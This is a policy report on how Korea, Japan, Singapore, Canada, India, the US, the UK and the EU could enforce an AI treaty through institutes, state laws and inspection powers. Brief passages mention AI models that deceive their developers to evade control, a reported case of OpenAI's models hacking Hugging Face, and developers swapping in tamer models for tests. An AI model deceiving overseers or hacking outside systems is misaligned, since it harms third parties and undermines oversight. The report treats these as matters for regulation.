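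The rest would require legislation that lets the ministry inspect without suspecting a violation, obliges companies to report training runs in advance, and sets fines high enough to matter to a large developer. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the presidential AI council decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, so an amendment is the natural route. The council also plans a separate law for defence and security, which the act excludes. If an AI treaty covered military models, Korea would have to base its declarations on two statutes.

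However, the amendments that took effect in July 2026 mainly promote the AI industry and encourage public bodies to buy AI, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025. Under Article 7 of the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), companies that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures, but the act has no penalties.

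The act set up an AI headquarters in the Cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, and all other ministers are members. Article 25 lets the headquarters request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public agencies. The headquarters may only "ask for necessary cooperation" from anyone else, including companies, and only when it finds this particularly necessary. Article 16 directs the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then to give guidance and advice.

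Guidance often works in Japan, where companies are used to following informal requests from ministries. But the Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials to treat a company worse for declining their guidance. If a developer didn't answer a ministry's question about a training run, the ministry would have to rely on another law, such as the one on personal data, and the question would have to fit that law's purpose.

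Japan's AI Safety Institute, set up in February 2024, is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry. The institute publishes guides on how to evaluate models and attack them in tests, and develops testing tools. Japan's 2025 AI act does not mention it. In its first AI plan under the act, adopted in December 2025, the Cabinet promised to strengthen the institute, but a plan cannot give it powers over companies.

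A provision at the end of Japan's act could matter more, because it requires the government to review the law in light of international trends and take whatever measures it finds necessary. An AI treaty would be a strong reason for such a review, although the Diet would still have to pass any penalties.

### A university centre and a regulator in Singapore

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government designated for the role in 2024. Its researchers work on testing, safe model design and ways of checking AI-generated content. Because it is part of a university, it has no authority over companies.

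The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), by contrast, is a statutory board under the digital development ministry. It regulates telecoms and broadcasting, leads the government's work on AI governance, and has developed a set of testing tools called AI Verify. It also helped pay for the university centre.

IMDA's AI rules are voluntary, including the framework for AI agents it published in January 2026. Singapore has no general AI law, and its 2023 national strategy favours measures adapted to each use, as Park notes. IMDA has legal powers over telecoms operators, but a developer that only trains models does not need a telecoms licence.

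Singapore's government knows far more about data centres than about AI models. Land and electricity are so scarce that it stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and since 2022 IMDA and the Economic Development Board have made companies compete for permission to add capacity. Applicants must explain what they want to build and how efficiently it would use power. A 2024 amendment to the Cybersecurity Act also lets the state designate major cloud and data-centre providers and require security information from them. Neither scheme requires companies to report the number of AI chips, but both could.

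### Canada after the failure of AIDA

Canada nearly had a strong AI statute. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of a June 2022 bill, would have let a minister demand records from companies, order independent audits and stop the use of a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The maximum fine would have been C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The act would have covered only international and interprovincial trade in AI, leaving other activities to the provinces.

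Critics complained that the bill left nearly everything important to later regulations, including which systems it would cover. In late 2023 the government proposed long amendments, which included new duties for general-purpose systems. A parliamentary committee was still working through the bill when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025 and the bill lapsed. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, soon made clear that the government would put adoption of AI ahead of regulation. Park traces the term "high-impact AI" in Korea's act to AIDA.

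The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, when the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) could still have become law. It belongs to the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. It conducts part of its research through CIFAR, which funds academics, and the rest through the National Research Council, the government's own laboratory.

Without AIDA, the Canadian institute can fund studies and test models whose weights anyone can download, but it can test other models only if their developers agree. It can also advise the minister, but the minister has no general power to act on the advice. The privacy commissioner can investigate how an AI company uses personal data, but has no mandate to investigate a model's hacking ability or a training run.

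If Canada joined a treaty, AIDA's powers to demand records and order audits would be a reasonable starting point. Its duties mostly applied to systems that companies make available or operate, so Parliament would have to extend them to unreleased models and data centres.

### India's hub and spokes

India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025. The institute has a hub in the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the electronics and IT ministry, while universities, laboratories and other partners take on research projects. The projects include work on removing unwanted knowledge from models, detecting deepfakes and reducing bias in Indian languages.

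The hub-and-spoke arrangement brings in experts from across a large country, but nobody at a spoke works for a regulator. A treaty authority needs people it can send to a site at short notice and hold responsible for the secrets they see. A university team with a research grant would need new contracts and security clearances before it could take on this work.

The ministry's *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 rule out a general AI law for now and leave AI applications to the existing regulators in each field. In a passage that Park quotes, they state that India's approach is "not to regulate the underlying technology itself". A treaty on training would regulate that technology. The guidelines give the institute a technical role in testing and standards, alongside a governance group that coordinates ministries.

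India's electronics ministry can act against some AI services under the Information Technology Act of 2000. New rules under that law, in force since February 2026, require online platforms to label AI-generated content and remove unlawful material quickly. The ministry has been wary of going further. In March 2024 it told platforms to get permission before offering unreliable AI models to the public, then dropped the demand two weeks later after start-ups and investors objected.

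India's most useful power for a treaty comes from cybersecurity. The ministry's computer emergency team, CERT-In, can demand information from data centres and other companies, and refusal can mean up to a year in prison. Since 2022 it has required data centres and cloud providers to keep records for five years of their customers' verified names, when they rented the service and their stated purpose. An AI inspectorate would want almost the same information, but CERT-In may use the power only for cybersecurity.

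### Does Korea break the pattern?

In all five countries, the people who understand models work in one body and the officials who can compel companies work in another.

| | Where the institute sits | Who can compel companies | What the power is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | ETRI, a state-funded laboratory | Science ministry | AI safety, including very large models |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Nobody under the AI act | Other laws, such as personal data |
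| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | IMDA and the cybersecurity commissioner | Telecoms, broadcasting and cybersecurity |
| Canada | Federal industry department, with two research partners | Privacy commissioner and other regulators | Personal data and other existing fields |
| India | Hub in the IndiaAI Mission, with research partners | Electronics and IT ministry | Online content and cybersecurity |

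Korea follows the pattern too, since the institute cannot use the ministry's powers. But the ministry can ask a company directly about a training run if it suspects a breach of Article 32. Elsewhere, an official would have to present the question as one about something else.

South Korea's AI framework would be valuable to a treaty because it already includes a computing threshold in law, a ministry that receives reports, a right to enter premises and a contact person for each large foreign developer. Japan, Singapore, Canada and India would have to create most of these from scratch. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* calls the Korean framework "largely an empty shell" and expects serious oversight to come from privacy law. That is a fair description of the first year, when the ministry is barely investigating.

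The separation between institute and ministry need not be a problem in itself. An AI ministry could borrow an institute's staff, as the UK's chemical weapons authority borrows its technical adviser, if the law let those staff see what the inspectors see.

### Data centres would be most of the work

Local companies make few of the models that these countries' authorities would want to check. In August 2026, Korea's AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, said the government should review whether its national model project could still narrow the gap with the frontier (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Ha also warned that export controls on leading foreign models could return at any time. Canada has Cohere, and Japan and India have their own developers, but none is close to the leading American companies.

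Korea and India, however, are due to receive many AI chips. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 processors to Korea's government and companies, and Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, India, the same month. Much of this capacity will be used to answer users' questions or serve local businesses, but a foreign developer could also rent some of it to train models.

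A cluster of 50,000 H100 processors running at full speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. If an American company rented one in Korea and kept the resulting model to itself, Korean law would probably not require anyone to file a report, because the developer would not have provided AI in Korea and the building's owner would not have developed any AI.

Under a treaty, the Korean authority would start with the owner, from whom it would need a register of the chips, the name of each tenant and the dates of each rental. It could check this information against customs records and electricity bills, since a cluster of that size draws roughly 70 megawatts with its servers and cooling. The owner would not usually know what the tenant had computed. That information would have to come from the tenant, and so perhaps from the American authority.

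The inspectorate could then check the two declarations against each other. Over a 30-day month, the cluster could perform at most about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the American declaration reported 2 × 10²⁶ operations there, at least one declaration would have to be wrong. A figure of 4 × 10²⁵ would be plausible, because training runs often achieve only a third or so of the chips' theoretical speed. If the company declared just 10²⁴, the inspectorate would ask what else the cluster had been doing that month. The OPCW makes a similar comparison when one country reports exporting a chemical and another reports importing it.

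The host country alone would deal with missing chips. In February 2025 Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that were sent on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. They could act because someone had allegedly lied to the supplier about the servers' final destination. A treaty register would give the authority a reason to investigate even when no supplier had complained.

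To do all this, a host country needs electricians, auditors and customs officers more than experts in testing models, but the five institutes have mostly recruited experts in testing models. The Singaporean and Indian bodies that already collect information about data centres might be a better place to start on the register than the institutes.

### The network of institutes

Japan, Korea, Singapore and Canada are founding members of an international network of institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The other founding members were Australia, the EU, France, Kenya, the UK and the US. In December 2025 the members changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. India and China were not among the ten members at the time.

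The new name describes the work better than the old one did, since members compare methods and run tests together. Singapore led one exercise in which institutes gave two models the same kinds of harmful request in ten languages, including Korean, Japanese and Telugu, and had both people and an AI model grade the answers. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the AI grader made enough mistakes that people still had to check it. Both models had downloadable weights, so the institutes did not need the developers' permission. A later exercise tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

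The network is not based on a treaty and has no inspectors. It cannot require a member to test a model or a company to provide one, and members have no duty to accept each other's results. It also cannot halt a model's development, which the network in the conditional treaty could do.

Its joint tests could still become part of a treaty. The OPCW sends chemical samples from its inspections to outside laboratories, which must do well in regular proficiency tests to stay on its list. Singapore, Korea and India all have laboratories on that list, and those laboratories analyse samples without any power to enter a chemical plant. The AI institutes could qualify in a similar way. The treaty organisation would give each of them a model with known dangerous abilities, see which institutes found them, and send real cases to the ones that did. A ministry in each country would still have to obtain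 the models in those cases.

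## What happens in federal states where provinces or states regulate AI?

The federal government is responsible to the other treaty members for compliance across the whole country, including in any state or province it cannot control. Article 27 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a country from using its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Under Article 29, a treaty binds a country's entire territory unless its members intended otherwise. The United States and India are not parties to the convention, but lawyers generally regard both rules as customary international law, which binds both countries anyway.

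The United States has already broken an international obligation because one of its states would not cooperate. In 2004, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners because American police had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction bound Texas without a law from Congress. Texas executed José Medellín that August, and the international court found the United States in breach.

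Some treaties, including the Council of Europe's AI convention, have a "federal clause", which lets a federal country limit its commitments to what its constitution allows its central government to do. In a treaty that requires countries to count chips, such a clause would be a serious loophole, because a developer could put its computing cluster in a province that those commitments did not cover.

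### What three American states collect

The US Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, the Daily Herald reported.

The three laws share a template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold now, but cites forecasts of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by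 2030.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

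The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also creates a register of large developers. From January, a large developer must file a statement naming its main owners and three people for officials to contact in order to build, release or run a frontier model in New York. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is very little for a company of that size.

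Illinois has a similar register and is the only one of the three to require outside audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives the auditor access to the company's unredacted safety documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. State officials receive only a redacted report.

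| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, with incident reports also going to the attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
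| Register of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine for a reporting failure | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks from 2028 |

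The summaries of risk from internal use matter most for a treaty. A large developer must send them even if it never releases the model, so the three states will receive information that AISI can only ask for and that the EU AI Office may have no right to demand. But the developer assesses the risk and writes the summary itself, and none of the three acts gives officials a right to enter its premises and check.

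### Could the reports feed a declaration?

A company with headquarters in San Francisco, an office in New York and customers in Chicago that discovered a serious incident on 1 March 2027 would have to tell New York and Illinois by 4 March and California by 16 March. A federal authority that collected the reports would receive three accounts of the same incident, and the details might differ because the company had learned more between reports. A shared reference number would make the reports easy to match, but the acts do not require one.

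The authority would also miss some incidents that other governments would want to know about. All three acts limit a "critical safety incident" to one that involves death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the hack under this definition only if its models had deceived OpenAI itself.

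California can also sue AI companies. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026). A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents, but it takes months or years, so the documents may arrive after the fixed date for a treaty declaration.

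The state reports contain very little of the other information a declaration would need. A company's entry in New York's register will show that it has a frontier model, but not how much computation went into it, when training began or where the chips are. None of the three acts requires a developer to give notice before each training run. A start-up with no revenue would not be on the register. It would have to report incidents, but the three acts set no fine for a small developer that failed to do so.

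New York could fill some of these gaps without a new law, because its office may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A requirement to report the amount of computation in each training run would fit that purpose fairly well. But the act applies to developers, so a demand for chip serial numbers from a data-centre owner that trains no models would fall outside it.

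The federal government also might not receive the reports. California and Illinois may send it incident reports, but their lists of what they may send do not include the summaries on internal use. New York may send both kinds of document to "other governmental entities". In all three states, state officials decide whether to send them. If they withheld a report that the treaty required, the United States would be in breach and could not plead state law as a defence.

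### The fight over preemption

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Under the Constitution, federal statutes, treaties, and regulations within an agency's authority have this effect. President Donald Trump has tried for a year to get rid of state AI laws without a new statute.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes federal attempts to override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The same order threatened states that had "onerous" AI laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties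 group, answered that the FTC had no authority to do this.

No court has settled the argument. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's act, but in May the state replaced it with a weaker one before any judge ruled. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states had continued to regulate AI.

Congress could preempt the state laws, and its proposals have narrowed over the year. A draft from June would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

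Broadband Breakfast reported that in November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed "floor preemption" instead, in which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. This approach may do well in the next Congress because Democrats will control both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect that the midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

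The June and July proposals would have replaced the state duties on developers with federal ones, but if the Justice Department's task force defeated the state laws in court, nothing would replace them. No standing rule would require developers to report serious incidents. The quarterly summaries, which are the only regular reports on unreleased models that American law requires, would end, as would the registers and the Illinois audits. A federal treaty authority would then have to build its own reporting system from nothing, and the companies it needed reports from would have just been released from filing them.

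The state laws allow a developer to comply with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, if state officials have designated the federal rule as at least roughly as strict. Illinois accepts only a federal law that also requires equivalent audits. New York also requires a copy of every report sent to the federal government. A law implementing an AI treaty could use these clauses to replace the overlapping reports without a dispute over preemption.

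### Birds, chemicals and the reach of a treaty

The US Congress can implement a treaty even on a subject that would otherwise belong to the states. The leading case is *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which concerned migratory birds. Congress passed a law to protect the birds in 1913, but two federal courts ruled that hunting was a matter for the states. In 1916 the United States made a treaty on the birds with Britain, which acted for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing the new law. The Supreme Court upheld the law because the treaty was valid and Congress could do what was necessary to carry it out.

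*Bond v. United States* (2014) shows where that power may become uncertain. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, discovered that her husband had made her friend pregnant. She put toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times, and the friend burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. That law made it a crime to use almost any toxic chemical to hurt someone.

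All nine justices sided with Bond. Six avoided the constitutional question by holding that Congress had not clearly extended the law to ordinary local crimes. The other three thought that the law covered Bond's conduct but that the Constitution did not allow Congress to regulate it. *Missouri v. Holland* remains good law, but some justices wanted to narrow it.

A US AI law could probably survive without relying on the treaty power. Congress can regulate trade between the states, and a developer that trains a frontier model buys chips, electricity and cloud services across state lines. The main lesson of *Bond* is that the law should define its scope precisely. If it covered "any AI model that can cause harm", judges might read it narrowly, as they did with "any toxic chemical". A fixed computing threshold and an express statement that the law covers models a company keeps for itself would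 leave much less doubt about its scope.

### Canada and India

In 1935 the Canadian government passed three laws on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages to implement international labour conventions it had ratified. Ontario objected, and the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, struck the laws down in the *Labour Conventions* case of 1937. The federal government may sign a treaty on any subject, but only the provinces can pass laws to implement it if the subject falls under their jurisdiction.

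Whether Canada's federal government could implement an AI treaty alone would depend on how a court classified the treaty's subject. Provinces control property and most business within their borders, so a court might treat a register of chips in private buildings as a provincial matter. The federal government would have a good argument that the treaty's subject is a matter of national concern, the ground on which the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a national carbon price in 2021. The Court relied partly on the harm that one province's failure to act would do to the others, and an undeclared training run in Alberta could harm people in Ontario in much the same way.

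The provinces have useful information whatever the courts decide. In Quebec, for example, the energy minister must approve new electricity connections of 5 megawatts or more. Each H100 processor uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 5 megawatts can power about 3,600 of them. The ministry should therefore already have a file on any large cluster with a new connection.

Article 253 of India's constitution lets Parliament make any law needed to implement a treaty, including on subjects that normally belong to the states. Parliament can also give duties to state officials, which would help with inspections because the police work for the states. The difficulty is political, because India's government does not want to regulate AI.

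### Federal takeover, delegation or collection

The United States handles chemical declarations entirely at the federal level. Companies report directly to the federal government, on one form and by one deadline, wherever their plants are. For AI, this is the only arrangement that would cover the whole country from the start. Congress could leave state safety laws in place, including Illinois's audit requirements, because the treaty authority would need control only of the declarations.

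Delegating the work to state bodies has a precedent in nuclear regulation. The federal regulator lets about 40 states license many radioactive materials but regulates power reactors itself. Doing the same for AI would mean persuading dozens of states to set up offices they don't have. Texas, for example, hosts some of the largest AI data centres but is not one of the three states with frontier AI laws. Congress could not order Texas to take part. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers, and the same principle would apply to state AI officials.

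A federal authority that only collected state reports could start soonest, at least for incident reports. New York's office could forward its reports starting in January under current law. But the authority would be vouching to other governments for information from only three of the 50 states, and it would have no power to check that information.

| | United States | Canada | India |
|---|---|---|---|
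| Federal takeover | Congress can do it by statute | Depends on whether courts treat AI as a federal subject | Parliament can do it under Article 253 |
| Delegation | Only to states that agree | Only to provinces that agree | Parliament can assign duties to state officials |
| Collecting regional reports | Possible for incidents, but not for training runs or chips | Electricity records would help, but provinces would have to share them | No comparable state reports to collect |

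The best arrangement for the United States is probably for the federal government to take over declarations on training and chips and receive copies of incident reports from the states. The authority could then check companies' declarations against those reports. For example, if a developer told New York about a dangerous new model that it used only internally, but its federal declaration listed no training run that could have produced the model, officials would know to question the developer.

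Canada could try the same thing and defend it in court, but if it lost after ratifying the treaty, it would still be bound by obligations that only the provinces could fulfil. It would be safer to get the provinces' written agreement before ratifying, particularly from those with cheap power and large data centres.

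## What powers of entry do data protection and telecoms regulators hold?

Data protection and telecoms regulators can enter a company's offices, examine its computers and copy what they find. Several can do so without suspecting a breach. AISI and CAISI have no such power, and the EU AI Office has it only for AI systems, not for the models those systems are built on.

Data protection and telecoms regulators already inspect companies whose evidence is on servers, so their powers are a useful guide to the legal powers an AI inspection would need. They also have some authority over most AI developers, since training data nearly always includes personal information. But each regulator may use its powers only for its own subject, such as privacy or online safety.

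### From a letter to a warrant in the UK

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforced British data protection law until 30 September 2026, when a new Information Commission took over. The regulator's powers stayed the same, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

A London developer that had trained a model on personal data would probably hear from the Commission in writing first. Under section 142 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, the Commission can send a company an information notice requiring it to provide whatever information the Commission reasonably needs for its work. It can also send one to anyone else, such as a former employee, when investigating a suspected breach. If the recipient doesn't answer, a court can order them to.

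An assessment notice under section 146 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* lets the Commission's staff enter a company's premises even if they do not suspect wrongdoing. They can inspect equipment, view data on the company's computers, take copies, ask for explanations and watch the company process personal data, but they can interview only willing employees. Since February 2026 the Commission has also been able to make the company pay an approved expert to write a report. The Commission can fine a company that ignores an information or assessment notice up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

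The company can delay complying with an assessment notice by appealing. It normally has 28 days to appeal and need not comply during that time. If it appeals, it can wait for the tribunal's decision. The Commission can cut the delay to seven days if it explains why the matter is urgent, and to less than that if it also suspects a breach.

Appeals can delay investigations. The UK Independence Party appealed against an ICO information notice in November 2017. The tribunal dismissed the appeal in July 2018, calling the party's answers brief, inadequate and possibly inaccurate, but the party appealed again. A year after the first appeal, the ICO still could not pursue that part of its investigation.

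If a company keeps the staff out, the Commission can ask a judge for a warrant. Schedule 15 to the *Data Protection Act 2018* allows one if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and to expect evidence of it on the premises, or if the company has disobeyed an assessment notice. The Commission must normally have given seven days' written notice demanding access and been unreasonably refused. The company can then argue its case before the judge. The judge can waive these steps if the matter is urgent or if a warning would defeat the purpose of the search.

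Officers with a warrant can use reasonable force, test equipment, seize documents and require people on the premises to explain what the officers find. Obstructing them is a crime punishable only by a fine. Under the newer provisions on *Interview notices*, the Commission can also make people attend an interview and answer questions, but only if it suspects a breach.

### Sixteen days to search Cambridge Analytica

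The best-known use of such a warrant was at Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy in London. An academic had used a quiz app to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users, and the company bought some of the results to help target American voters.

The ICO demanded the company's records on 7 March 2018 and got no response, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and the ICO*. By 19 March, two days after the *Observer* published its report on the data, it was public knowledge that the ICO would seek a warrant. ICLR's *Weekly Notes* (2018) reports that it took time to find a suitable judge, that the hearing stopped partway through, and that it then had to move to another courtroom because the recording equipment did not work. The judge granted the warrant at about 7 p.m. on Friday 23 March.

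HuffPost UK reported that people saw crates leaving the company's offices while the application was pending. The crates may have had nothing to do with the investigation, but the company had plenty of warning if it wanted to remove something.

ICO officers entered Cambridge Analytica's offices at 8 p.m., less than an hour after the ICO got its warrant, according to the BBC's *Cambridge Analytica offices searched over data storage*, and finished at 3 a.m. They later searched other premises under a second warrant. At one location they found disconnected and physically damaged servers, according to the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018).

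The ICO carried out its search 16 days after its first demand. Inspectors could have given notice, completed their visit and left within a week under the rules for a Schedule 2 chemical plant. The ICO was acting under an older law, but the current one keeps the seven days' notice.

The ICO took far longer to understand the evidence than to obtain it. In a letter to MPs, the ICO (2020) reported reviewing 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. Several devices were encrypted or damaged, and staff had to infer how the company had used the data from what they could recover. The ICO closed the investigation with this letter in October 2020, two and a half years after the search. It also reported that the company had planned to move its data abroad to avoid the regulator, but ceased trading before it could do so.

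International inspectors with a few days on site could not work like this. Developers would need to keep training records in an agreed form, as chemical plants do for the mass balance, so that inspectors knew which logs to open and what the totals should be.

### Ofcom's live demonstrations

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, gained similar powers under the Online Safety Act 2023. The act covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content with each other, so it does not apply to an AI developer that runs none of these.

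Ofcom can demand information in writing and watch remotely as a platform's algorithm works in real time, according to Mondaq. It can commission a report from an outside expert at the company's expense. Once it has opened an investigation, it can require the company's managers and staff to attend interviews.

Schedule 12 to the act, *OFCOM’s powers of entry, inspection and audit*, lets Ofcom enter a company's business premises without a warrant after seven days' notice. Ofcom need only believe that the company uses the premises to provide a regulated service. Its inspectors can examine equipment, copy documents and require anyone there to answer relevant questions. Ofcom can also order the company to perform a test or demonstration during the visit. For a longer audit, it must give 28 days' notice and can interview only willing staff.

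The power to require a test is the closest of these powers to model access. An AI inspector with the same power could bring questions about hacking or biological weapons and have the developer run its model on them while the inspector watched. The inspector wouldn't have to take the model's weights away or even see them.

Seven days would be long enough for a dishonest developer to prepare a tamer model for the test. A treaty could make this harder by requiring developers to declare a cryptographic fingerprint of each model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could recompute the fingerprint on site. They would also have to check that the model they were testing was running on the weights in that file.

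Intentionally obstructing Ofcom's inspectors can lead to up to two years in prison, and breaches of the Online Safety Act can bring fines of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, according to Bristows' *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act*. Ofcom expects to use its powers of entry and audit less often than it issues written demands.

### Surprise visits in the EU

Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives every national data protection authority a right of access to companies' premises and data-processing equipment, without requiring suspicion. Each authority must follow its own country's procedural law, so the details vary.

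Ireland matters most because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Officers of its Data Protection Commission can enter business premises at any reasonable time, search them, copy or remove records and question staff. They need a warrant only if someone has kept them out or if they want to enter a home without consent. Anyone who obstructs them can face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €250,000. Under the GDPR, a company that refuses access can also be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

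The Irish commission used this power on Facebook in 2020. On 3 February the company told the commission that it would launch a dating service in the EU ten days later, but supplied no documents about the risks to users. Irish officers inspected Facebook's Dublin office and collected documents on 10 February, before the service was available in the EU, and Facebook postponed the launch. An AI authority would want to be able to inspect a developer in the same way before a model is released.

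The European Commission can inspect companies without notice when it suspects a breach of competition law. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff to explain facts and documents. A company that obstructs them risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover, and if the Commission has formally ordered the inspection, it can also impose daily penalties to force the company to submit. Some national laws require a court's permission before the police can help.

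Staff may delete digital evidence even during a surprise inspection. When the European Commission inspected the American company International Flavors & Fragrances in 2023, a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. Inspectors noticed and recovered the messages, and the Commission fined the company €15.9 million in 2024. An AI company's staff could delete training logs just as quickly, so inspectors would need the power to freeze records as soon as they gave notice.

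The Digital Services Act gives the Commission similar powers over online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its officials can require a company to explain its algorithms and give access to its IT systems, and they can bring outside experts. They do not have to open formal proceedings first.

### The laws that admit chemical inspectors

Under section 25 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, a British minister can let international chemical weapons inspectors enter a site without a judge's approval. The minister signs an authorisation that describes the area and names each member of the inspection team. The inspectors then have the rights of entry and inspection that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives them. According to Acts Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, these include unimpeded access to the site and the right to interview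 its staff.

Police officers can help the inspectors and use reasonable force. The company can ask to see the authorisation, but no court may hear a challenge to it, or any other challenge that would delay the inspection, until the inspection is over. Obstructing the inspection is a crime punishable by a fine. The inspectors have immunities like those of diplomats, and their equipment and samples are exempt from customs duties and cannot be searched or seized.

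This gives a minister a lot of power, and a company can complain about an unlawful inspection only after the inspectors have seen its secrets. However, a delay of even a few days could make the inspection worthless. The convention also limits what a minister can authorise by setting out the types of inspection and the inspectors' rights.

The United States could not copy this approach because the Fourth Amendment to its Constitution protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. The leading case on routine inspections is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). In 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to look around the working areas of Bill Barlow's plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. Barlow asked whether anyone had complained, and the inspector said no, the business had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow then asked for a search warrant and, because the inspector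 had none, refused entry.

The Supreme Court sided with Barlow but made the warrant easy to get. The government could get one by showing a judge that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of employees in each industry, even without evidence that the business had broken a rule. Lawyers call this an administrative warrant.

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 applies the same idea to foreign inspectors. The government first asks the company for consent. If the company refuses a routine inspection, the government must give a judge a sworn statement that the convention is in force, the site is subject to inspection and the selection followed the proper method. It must also give the judge the reasons the inspectorate in The Hague has given for choosing the site. If the company refuses a challenge inspection, which another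 member state demands, the government needs a criminal warrant and so must show probable cause.

| Power | Is suspicion needed? | Usual notice | Is a court order needed? | Copies and questions | Penalty for obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Information Commission: assessment notice | No | 28 days, or longer if the company appeals | Only if the company refuses | Copies; willing staff only | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
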